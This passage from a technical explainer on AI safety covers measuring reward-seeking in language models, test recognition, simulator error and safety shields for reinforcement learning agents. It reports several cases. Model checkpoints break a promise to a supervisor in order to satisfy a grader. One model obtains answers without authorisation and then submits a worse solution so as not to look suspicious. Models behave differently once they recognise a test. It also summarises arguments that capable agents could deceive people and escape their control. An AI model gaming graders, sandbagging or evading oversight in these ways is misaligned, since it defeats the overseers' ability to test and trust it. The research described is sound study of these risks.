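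The researchers had helped the attacker by letting it practise against a fixed copy of its victim. A warehouse cart has no opponent searching for its weaknesses, so for the cart the result shows only that a blind spot can survive very extensive training. The result is more relevant to software agents that read text written by strangers, some of whom will look for ways to make the agent fail. Go also favours the defender, because its rules never change and nobody disputes who won.

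### Language models that follow their grader

The researchers could expose the coin agent's aim by moving the coin. It is harder to tell whether a model is pursuing the developer's intended goal or trying to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Both aims lead to the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts that describe what the grader rewards and what someone else, such as the developer, prefers. They then trained one copy of the model on documents in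 which the grader wants some feature f and the developer wants the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f in the first copy) − (rate of f in the second copy).

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the developer has a gap of −100.

The second party is necessary because a model whose only goal is to please users might infer that they like whatever the grader rewards. In early experiments, where the documents described only one party at a time, the test models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount for either party. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model that saw them there might recognise a test.

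The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For the model trained to please the user, its results on three other sets of tasks slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model.

They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The features were matters of programming style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. This growth was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as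 users and a fictional EU law, the gap changed comparatively little.

A further experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise in 87 per cent of runs. When the preferences were swapped, it broke its promise in 9 per cent. An early checkpoint did so in 40 and 24 per cent of runs respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate even before it saw any documents, so the documents did little to make it dishonest, but a belief that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest.

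*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account, gives a blunter example. In it, a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

The same method gave a larger gap for models that had learned to hack their rewards. After such training, the average gap on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Both are open models.

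These results show that reinforcement learning can strengthen this aim, but not that it always does. The o3 checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released, and the measurements cover only programming and a few tests of honesty. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. The two studies used different models with different training, so comparing them does not show why their results differed.

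A designer can correct the coin agent by adding levels in which running right and getting the coin conflict. If a model does aim to earn reward, however, adding training tasks may not remove that aim. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well in any new training task, because the grader scores those tasks too. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may then change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward in that setting.

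Aims other than the grader's approval would also fit the training record. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might care about how strongly training reinforces each action, or about being deployed, whatever its reward. These aims could produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards.

### Why such habits spread

Training can only reinforce a habit that the model already shows now and then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how fast a habit spreads based on how common it is at the start of reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. By then, the model has already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers.

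The prediction applies to GRPO, the method that scores each answer relative to others in its group. If a share x of answers shows the habit, and their average score is A, the habit gains weight in each batch by

k · x · A,

where k is a constant of the training recipe and the weight is on a logarithmic scale. Suppose answers with the habit earn g standard deviations more than the others. The group's average then lies gx above those others, so A is g(1 − x) for the habit and −gx for the alternatives. The habit gains kgx(1 − x), the alternatives lose the same amount, and the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x) rises by 2kgx(1 − x) per batch.

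A rare habit therefore grows slowly at first, because few answers contain it and each batch reinforces it only a little. If g stays constant, a habit that starts in 1 per cent of answers takes about eight times as many batches to reach 50 per cent as one that starts in 10 per cent. The rarer habit is also easy to miss for most of that time. After half the batches, it appears in only about 2 per cent of answers, and it rises from 10 to 50 per cent in the last eighth. A test during training could therefore find little sign of the habit shortly before it becomes common.

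The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its behaviour afterwards, but that how often a behaviour occurs can change dramatically during training. Predicting how common a habit will be afterwards requires knowing both how often it occurs beforehand and how much reward it will earn.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations they have mostly only argued about. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

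Training in more environments could favour a general habit of working out what the grader rewards over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 batches. If they all come from one environment, every batch reinforces both the local trick and the general habit. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, only 100 batches reinforce each local trick, while all 10,000 can still reinforce the general habit. This assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the next. For the same reason, variety also favours skills that developers want, such as careful reading or arithmetic.

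Variety in training can therefore make an agent more or less safe. Putting the coin in many different places would have fixed the coin agent's behaviour, because always running to the right would no longer have worked. But variety may also make learning to find out what earns reward more useful than learning any particular skill. This outcome is not inevitable, since a model can learn actions that earn high reward without representing the grader at all.

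### Training and testing in an imperfect simulator

A simulator lets a designer create situations that would be rare or dangerous in reality, so the agent visits states it would otherwise miss. The simulator uses a world model, a description of how the environment responds to actions, and any error in that description can change which policy looks best.

Suppose the simulated ledge is a little too safe, with one fall in 10,000 runs instead of one in 1,000. With C = 2,000, the ledge route scores 9.80 in the simulator and the floor scores 9. In reality, the ledge scores 7.99. The simulator's probabilities are wrong by only 0.0009, but that error reverses the order of the two routes.

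*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, calls two world models exploitable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that two world models are exploitable whenever their rankings of the policies differ, provided that neither ranks all policies as equal and the set of policies contains an open set. Like the matching theorem about proxy rewards, this result still holds if the designer considers only policies close to the best one.

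For any finite list of policies, some different reward always preserves their order. The paper gives a counterexample showing that the same is not always true of world models. J is a weighted sum of rewards, but it depends on transition probabilities in a more complicated way. For example, if a run crosses the same slippery patch three times, the chance of a safe run depends on the cube of the chance of one safe crossing. Probabilities must also lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, whereas a designer can choose rewards freely.

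A short list can still be safe. A simulator ranks the floor and the ledge correctly if its probability of a fall is above about 0.0005. But nobody has yet found a general condition for identifying which lists and tasks have this property.

The paper also offers a weaker guarantee, which ignores small disagreements. Let ε be the largest disagreement the designer will tolerate, so that the two world models never both prefer opposite policies by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state, over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee holds as long as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

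H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Largest error in the simulator's probabilities | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

The designer needs a simulator about a hundred times as accurate to plan about ten times as far, because errors accumulate over the steps of a plan.

A large penalty shortens the horizon further. The formula measures ε as a share of the reward range, which a penalty of 2,000 widens to 2,010. If the designer still tolerates a disagreement of one point, an error of 0.0001 now allows fewer than three steps instead of 101. Raising C makes the agent more careful about falls but also makes the ranking more sensitive to the simulator's estimate of their probability.

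The horizon is a worst case, and most pairs of world models will disagree by less. Designers can reduce the risk by making the simulator pessimistic, for example by treating any transition with little data as a dead end. Knowing δ is harder because it is the largest error anywhere, including in states that nobody has observed, so the designer needs knowledge that training and testing did not provide. A forecast from test scores has a similar weakness, since it assumes that the test and real use contain the same kinds of situation.

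### When the agent can tell a test from real use

Tests may differ from real use in ways that the agent can detect. The state then includes whether the agent is being tested, so an agent can act safely in every test state and differently elsewhere. However many tests are run, none will visit the states where such an agent acts dangerously.

Partial recognition also weakens a test. Suppose an agent recognises a test with probability d and then never fails, while in all other runs, including real use, it fails with probability p. Its failure rate in tests is (1 − d)p. The 2,995 clean runs from earlier would show that this rate is below 0.001, so p could be as high as 0.001/(1 − d). That is one run in 100 if d is 0.9, and one in ten if d is 0.99. A tester who knew d could compensate by doing more runs, unless d was exactly 1.

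In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues give this as a central reason for restricting some systems altogether. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose actions for their effects over a long period. They argue that such an agent, whether or not reinforcement learning produced it, has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control because people might otherwise interrupt its plan.

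They think tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to uncover this tendency. If a test gives the agent no real chance to escape control, a capable agent may notice this, and then its best plan is to behave well whatever its aims are. If the test does give it a real chance, the test itself is dangerous, as *Position* (2025) also points out in arguing for regulation based on the sequences of actions that agents carry out on their own. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, describes the concern as the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested.

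Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

The argument holds only if the agent has an aim that extends beyond the test and can reliably recognise tests. Neither was true of the coin agent. It had the wrong aim but did not hide it, and a single rearranged level was enough to reveal it.

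The first assumption also fails for some models that seek reward. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from models that use approval to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding retraining. The first kind would probably keep behaving well under any monitoring it treated as a grader, but the second would have no reason to once its supervisors could no longer affect what it cares about. Measuring the gap does not show which kind a model is, because both follow the grader while it is present.

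As for the second assumption, models recognise tests often but imperfectly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline. A model that can answer this question when asked may not consider it unprompted, so the figure does not show how often recognition changes behaviour.

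Evidence from 2026 covers what models do unprompted, though much of it concerns awareness of a grader rather than the ability to tell tests from real use. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also collect findings from other developers' reports. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. An Anthropic report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

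A test for reward-seeking can give misleading results if the model realises it is being tested. In a few transcripts that the researchers picked by hand, models recognised the setup as a test. One decided that a stated grader preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. GPT-5.5 also suspected a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. These answers could be mistaken for evidence that the models do not seek reward.

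An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat real use as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that during security exercises, some of its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. More realistic tests would not fully solve the problem for such an agent, because it may still doubt that anything is real.

These measurements support a weaker conclusion than that of Cohen and colleagues. Tests of current models still find many failures, so models' ability to recognise tests has not made testing useless. But a clean result is weaker evidence about a model that often recognises tests, and the tester seldom knows d. The proposal in *Science* is about agents capable enough to make d close to 1, and today's measurements are only indirect evidence about such agents.

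Researchers can also look for evidence beyond the agent's visible behaviour. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal activity that distinguished environments with more opportunities for hacking from those with fewer, and the distinction grew over training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore affected what the model did, which a transcript alone could not have established. The researchers may still have missed other ways in which the model represents a test.

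Another way is to change what the model believes without giving it a prompt that looks like a test. Højmark and colleagues did this and found no clear case in which a model doubted the planted beliefs. But the models often failed to recall those beliefs in some tasks, so a small gap can mean that the documents used to plant them had little effect. The researchers recommend checking models repeatedly during training, not just at the end.

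Training can cause the problem as well as conceal it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) studied four small test environments in which language models could learn shortcuts, including one where the model appeared safe only in situations that resembled a test. In some cases, the model's ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once learned. The paper therefore recommends that developers inspect the reward rules, evaluation tools and training environments as well as the model's answers.

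## How does a shield enforce safety from outside the agent?

The delivery cart's policy may be a neural network with thousands of parameters, and a proof about whole runs has to cover both the network and the cart's surroundings. A shield avoids most of this work. It is a separate program that checks each action before the cart carries it out, and blocks or replaces any action that is unsafe according to its world model. The safety proof concerns only the shield and the world model, so it holds for every policy, including one that picks actions at random.

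The world model can be far smaller than the agent's environment, because it needs only the details that affect safety. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, built shields for the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. A full description of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, largely because it includes which dots the player has eaten. The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player. Leaving them out reduced the model to about 10¹² states, which the researchers analysed in pieces of roughly a million. The largest maze took about six hours on one processor core.

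### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the standard construction for reinforcement learning. It treats the environment as an opponent that can choose any outcome the world model allows.

1. Write the safety property as a list of bad states.
2. Build the world model by listing, for each state and action, every state that could come next.
3. Mark the bad states.
4. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
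5. Repeat step 4 until it adds nothing.
6. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

For the cart, the procedure ends quickly:

| State | Action | Possible next states | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | None | None | Yes, as a bad state |
| Ledge | Drive on | Depot (after a delivery) or fallen | Yes, in the first round |
| Floor | Drive on | Depot (after a delivery) | No |
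| Depot | Take the floor route | Floor | No |
| | Take the ledge route | Ledge | |

The ledge gets a mark because the cart's only action there is to drive on, and it could fall. The depot stays unmarked because the cart can still choose the floor. A second round marks nothing new, so the shield allows the floor route and blocks the ledge route.

To build the shield, the designer needed to know only that a cart on the ledge can fall, not the fall probability or the penalty C. The shield reduces the cart's reward if the ledge is the more rewarding route. With C = 900, the shielded cart earns 9 per run instead of 9.09. With C = 2,000, the shield doesn't reduce the reward, since the floor is the better route anyway.

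In larger models, the marks spread backwards from the bad states, which makes the shield act early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while its valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out per second whether or not it is open. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed again, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. Closing it could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4. The marking procedure derived both limits from a model with 602 states; they were not written into the specification.

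### Why checking one step at a time is enough

Suppose the agent starts in an unmarked state. At least one action there cannot lead to a marked state, since otherwise step 4 would have marked the starting state. The shield allows only such actions, so the next state is also unmarked, and the same reasoning applies there. The agent therefore never reaches a bad state, and the shield always has at least one action to allow.

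This proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions. A cart with a faulty reward, or one that learned to follow a yellow line, may still choose badly among them, but the shield keeps it off the ledge. The proof holds only if the world model lists every outcome that can really happen.

The unmarked states form a set the agent can never leave, as in the proofs about networks over many steps. A verifier has to show that the network's own action keeps the agent inside the set, whereas a shield needs only some action that does, because it can force the agent to take that action.

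Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it must. For every blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the world model and in which a violation remains possible after that action, whatever the agent does next. A shield that allowed the action would be unsafe in that environment. But even a very unlikely violation counts as possible, so the shield would still block the ledge if the cart fell there only once in a billion runs.

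### Offering actions or correcting them

Designers can put a shield before or after the agent's choice. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which at the depot contains only the floor route. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action but replaces unsafe ones. If the cart chooses the ledge, the post-shield sends it along the floor.

A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of safe actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses a version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm, that accepts one. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain.

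Post-shields complicate learning, however, because the action the agent chose may not be the one that earned the reward. If the training program credits the reward to the agent's original choice, a cart that always chooses the ledge earns 9 every time, just as it would by choosing the floor. The cart therefore doesn't learn to avoid the ledge, and it would drive along it if someone removed the shield after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action the shield substituted.

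Alternatively, the training program can punish the agent for choosing the ledge, so it learns about the danger without falling. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The agent can then learn from several actions in one step.

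### Violations and reward with and without a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four settings. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured areas of a grid without hitting walls or another robot. In one version, it also could not stand on a bomb for more than two steps. Computing each shield took two seconds or less. Only the unshielded robots broke the rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. Another robot, trained without a shield but with a large penalty for unsafe actions, never reached as high a reward as the others.

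In the second setting, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned sooner. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations of two rules about surfacing and left the score unchanged. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much faster.

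Two later experiments add an opponent. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone has to deliver packages while a second drone may try to hit it. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward but only after many collisions. In an experiment by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, so it kept getting caught and its reward stayed low. The shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably.

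The absence of violations was expected, because the world models were exact and the proof therefore applied. The shield rarely reduced reward, which is more informative because one might expect a reduction. However, the comparison favours the shielded agents, which started with a correct description of the danger while the others had to discover it by trial and error. Avoiding collisions was also a large part of several tasks, which gave the shielded agents a further advantage because the shield already prevented collisions.

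### When every action carries some risk

The marking procedure fails if no action is completely safe. Suppose an accident also happened on the floor route once in a million runs. The procedure would then mark the floor as well as the ledge, and in the next round it would mark the depot, leaving the shield no action to allow.

A probabilistic shield therefore measures risk and compares it with a threshold. Let m(s) be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from state s. It is 1 in a bad state, and for other states a computer can find it by working backwards, much as in the marking procedure. The risk of taking action a in state s is then

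risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P is their probability. The shield allows the action if this risk is at or below the threshold. If no action qualifies, the software by Pranger and Könighofer allows only the least risky ones. The designer now has to know how likely each outcome is, and not merely which outcomes are possible.

In the original example, where the floor is harmless, the risk is 0.001 for the ledge route and 0 for the floor. A threshold of 0.0005 blocks the ledge and a threshold of 0.002 allows it.

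Jansen and colleagues introduced shields of this kind with a relative threshold, which compares each action's risk with that of the safest one available. Besides PAC-MAN, they tested a fork-lift truck that had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other trucks. The warehouse row is for a shield that covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. All figures are averages over training:

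| Task | Score without shield | Score with shield | Successful runs without | Successful runs with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-MAN, 1 ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| PAC-MAN, 2 ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| PAC-MAN, 3 ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| PAC-MAN, 4 ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |
| Warehouse | −186 | 420 | 16% | 71% |

The mazes with more ghosts were also larger. The PAC-MAN shields checked only ten steps ahead, too few to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. A shield that checks a limited number of steps can let the agent walk into a trap that closes after those steps.

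Some tolerance for risk can also help the agent learn. In a second drone experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course. Shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it fly between two buildings, slightly farther from the walls. These agents learned faster and earned more reward than an agent without a shield, and they also did better than an agent with a threshold of zero, which had to fly all the way round.

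Pranger and Könighofer placed an agent on a slippery path beside lava and used shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agents had few accidents and soon earned a high reward. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it slipped into the lava throughout training.

Researchers have begun to replace the exact world model with one estimated from data. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), a car learning to climb a hill was substantially safer during training with a shield of this kind, and its returns were broadly similar to an unshielded car's. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn only from recorded experience. On small datasets, shielded agents did better than unshielded ones on average and in the worst 1 per cent of cases. With enough data,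 the difference largely disappeared.

### Why small risks add up

With a threshold of 0.002 per delivery, the shield lets the cart take the ledge every time. Over 1,000 deliveries, the probability of at least one fall is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Extending the world model to cover all 1,000 deliveries would not fix this. The risk formula uses m, the lowest risk achievable afterwards, so it gives the risk of taking the ledge now and the floor from then on. That risk is 0.001 at every delivery, so the shield approves the ledge each time, even if the cart has never taken the floor.

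Jansen and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that a series of bad choices could make a violation likely despite their shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defends the design because counting past risks makes a shield harder to compute and tends to make it conservative, since it would restrict an agent for dangers it had already survived. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves out past risks to keep the computation manageable.

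A warehouse that wants at most a 0.2 per cent chance of a fall over 1,000 deliveries needs something stricter. One solution is to divide the total in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, give each step t its own threshold ε_t and require that

ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … ≤ ε,

where ε is the acceptable total. The probability of a violation is at most the sum of the risks at each step, so it stays within ε. With thresholds that shrink fast enough, this works even for runs of unlimited length.

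If the designer divides 0.002 equally over 1,000 deliveries, each gets a threshold of 0.000002. The ledge's risk is 500 times that threshold, so the cart never uses the ledge, even though the total would permit two trips. The designer could instead assign 0.001 to each of two deliveries and nothing to the rest, but would have to decide in advance which two.

### Carrying a risk budget

The agent itself can decide when to spend its risk if the shield keeps an account of what remains. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a budget q to the state, which is the highest probability of a violation still permitted from that point on. The agent chooses an action and also a new budget q(s′) for each state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts only choices that meet two conditions:

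Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q, and q(s′) ≥ m(s′) for every s′.

The first condition prevents the budget from growing on average. The second prevents the agent from promising less risk than the safest policy could achieve. In a bad state m is 1, so the budget there must be 1.

These conditions limit the total risk. If a run starts with a budget of 0.002, the average budget over all possible runs can never exceed 0.002. Every run that has ended in a fall has a budget of 1, so at most 0.2 per cent of runs can end that way without pushing the average above that limit.

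Suppose the cart starts 1,000 deliveries with this budget and takes the ledge on the first. It has to reserve a budget of 1 for the case in which it falls, so the budget q′ after a successful delivery must satisfy

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × q′ ≤ 0.002,

which gives q′ ≈ 0.001001. That is enough for a second trip by the ledge, after which about one in a million remains. A third trip would need 0.001, so the shield blocks it, and the cart takes the floor from then on. Its total probability of a fall is 1 − 0.999² = 0.001999.

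Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy trained behind this shield respects the limit both during and after training. They also prove that if the values of m are exact, the best policy behind the shield is the best of all policies that respect the limit. If the values are slightly too high, the loss of reward shrinks as they become more accurate, provided some policy stays strictly below the limit.

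The experiments ranged from a nine-by-nine grid to a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout. PPO without a shield usually learned only a little faster. It learned much faster on a task where the agent had to get past lava, because the shortest path was the easiest to find but too risky for the shielded agent. Two methods that train with a limit on average cost also seemed to learn to respect the limit, but the shielded agents clearly outperformed them in every task.

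This approach requires the learner to choose budgets as well as actions, and it assumes that the designer knows the probabilities. Later work relaxes that assumption. *ProSh* (2025) uses a budget for expected cost without a known model, but its conditions hold only approximately. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a risk budget for environments with uncertain probabilities and bounds the risk in the worst case that the uncertainty allows.

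### Can a shield be safe and still allow every safe policy?

The original shield, which tolerates no risk, never interferes with a policy that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is impossible in general once the designer accepts some risk. For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, the paper gives a five-state environment in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some policy that already meets it.

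A variant of the cart example shows why. Suppose a coin toss sends the cart to the north or the south aisle at the start of each run. Each aisle has a harmless floor route and a ledge route with a fall probability of 0.001, and the limit is 0.0005 falls per run. A cart that takes the ledge in only one aisle, whether north or south, falls in one run out of 2,000, which is just within the limit. A cart that takes the ledge in both aisles falls in one run out of 1,000, which exceeds it.

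Suppose the cart is in the north aisle and chooses the ledge. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the cart would have done in the south aisle, because the limit is on a probability across all possible runs. The shield observes only the current run, so it cannot determine what the cart would have done there. If the shield allows the ledge in both aisles, the worst of the three carts exceeds the limit. If it blocks the ledge in one aisle, it interferes with a cart that uses the ledge only in that aisle and was already safe.

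The budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does not contradict this theorem, because it requires more information from the agent. Before the coin toss, the agent has to divide its budget of 0.0005 between the aisles. It can assign 0.001 to the north and 0 to the south, or the reverse, but not 0.001 to both. An ordinary policy does not declare a split, so the shield would have to assume one.

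Heck and colleagues compare several ways of guessing what the agent would have done in situations that did not arise. An optimistic shield calculates as if the agent would have taken the safest actions there. It never blocks a policy within the limit, but in the example it would allow the ledge in both aisles. A pessimistic shield calculates as if the agent would have taken the most dangerous actions. It enforces the limit, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as a shield that tolerates no risk.

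What the researchers call saturated shields lie between these extremes. A saturated shield enforces the limit, but allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. In the example, one such shield allows the ledge only in the north and another only in the south. The theory gives no reason to prefer either, so the researchers use the agent's behaviour to choose. Their program starts with a strict shield, goes through the agent's recorded choices and permits each one if the enlarged shield would still be safe.

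The program can also do this while the agent is working, but it must wait until a run has ended before it updates the shield. If it started every run with the strict shield and updated it during the run, it would permit the ledge in whichever aisle the cart took, north or south. Each of the two enlarged shields is safe, but across runs the cart would use both ledges.

The researchers tested these shields on agents that maximised reward and ignored safety. The table shows the results for a limit of 20 per cent. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

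| Task | No shield | No risk tolerated | Threshold per action | Built from recorded choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% allowed | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 9.7%; 91% |
| Drone delivery | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Larger drone delivery | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 20.0%; 74% |

The threshold per action blocked nothing in two of the tasks, and the agent exceeded the limit in both. In the larger drone task, the threshold led to fewer violations and fewer blocked actions than the shield built from recorded choices, but this result was not guaranteed in advance. The experiment shows how much freedom each shield leaves the agent, but it did not measure how much reward the agent gains from that freedom.

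Keeping track of past choices took a manageable amount of computation and memory. The shields that learned while the agent worked handled about 700 checks per second in the slowest case, and none of the constructed shields needed more than 500 megabytes of memory.

### Backup controllers and barrier functions

Könighofer and colleagues note in their survey that no procedure can compute the least restrictive shield for every system with continuous positions and speeds. Engineers therefore often use a smaller set of safe states that they can describe easily.

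The Simplex architecture, a 1990s forerunner of shielding, gets this set from a simple backup controller. A complex controller runs the system as long as the backup could still bring it to safety, and otherwise the backup takes over. For the cart, the backup might brake. If the cart moves at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 1 metre to stop. If the system checks ten times a second, the cart travels another 20 centimetres before the next check, so the backup has to take over while the ledge is still at least 1.2 metres away.

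*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies this idea to a learning agent whose surroundings are partly unknown. The designer supplies a backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. Before each action, the shield predicts whether the backup could return the system to that region within a fixed number of steps, allowing for uncertainty in its learned model. The proof has to cover only the backup, which may be a linear formula, so the policy can be any neural network. In simulated control tasks, the method had no violations and earned more reward than other safe learning methods. However, the shield rejects some actions from which a better backup could have recovered.

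A control barrier function describes the safe set with a single formula. The designer chooses a function h of the state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In its simplest form, the condition on each action is

dh/dt ≥ −κ · h(x),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that action and κ is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts with a positive h and always obeys the condition therefore never reaches an unsafe state. A safety filter usually picks the action closest to the agent's choice that satisfies the inequality.

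Suppose h is the cart's distance from the ledge and the controller sets its speed directly. Driving towards the ledge at speed v makes h fall at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ κh. With κ = 0.5 per second, the cart may approach at 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, but only at 5 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. If the cart cannot change speed instantly, this h is unsuitable, because a fast cart near the ledge may not slow down in time. The designer could then subtract the stopping distance from h.

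Finding a suitable h is the hard part for complicated systems. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that restricts a learning agent using barrier functions of the form linear plus a constant. These functions are easy to compute, but their flat boundaries fit curved unsafe regions poorly, so the method must forbid many safe actions.

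## When do externally enforced constraints fail?

The shield keeps the delivery cart off the ledge only because its world model lists a fall as a possible outcome there. If the designer leaves out the fall, perhaps because nobody has seen one, the model lists delivery as the only outcome of driving along the ledge. The marking procedure then never marks the ledge, and the shield allows both routes. With C = 900, the cart takes the ledge on every run and falls about once in 1,000 runs. The safety proof is still valid for the model, but it doesn't apply to the real warehouse, where carts can fall.

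### The world model is wrong

A designer who doesn't know the risk can estimate it from data, most simply by using the observed frequency of falls. But about 90 per cent of the time, a set of 100 runs along the ledge includes no falls. The estimate is then zero, and a shield that relies on it lets the agent take the ledge.

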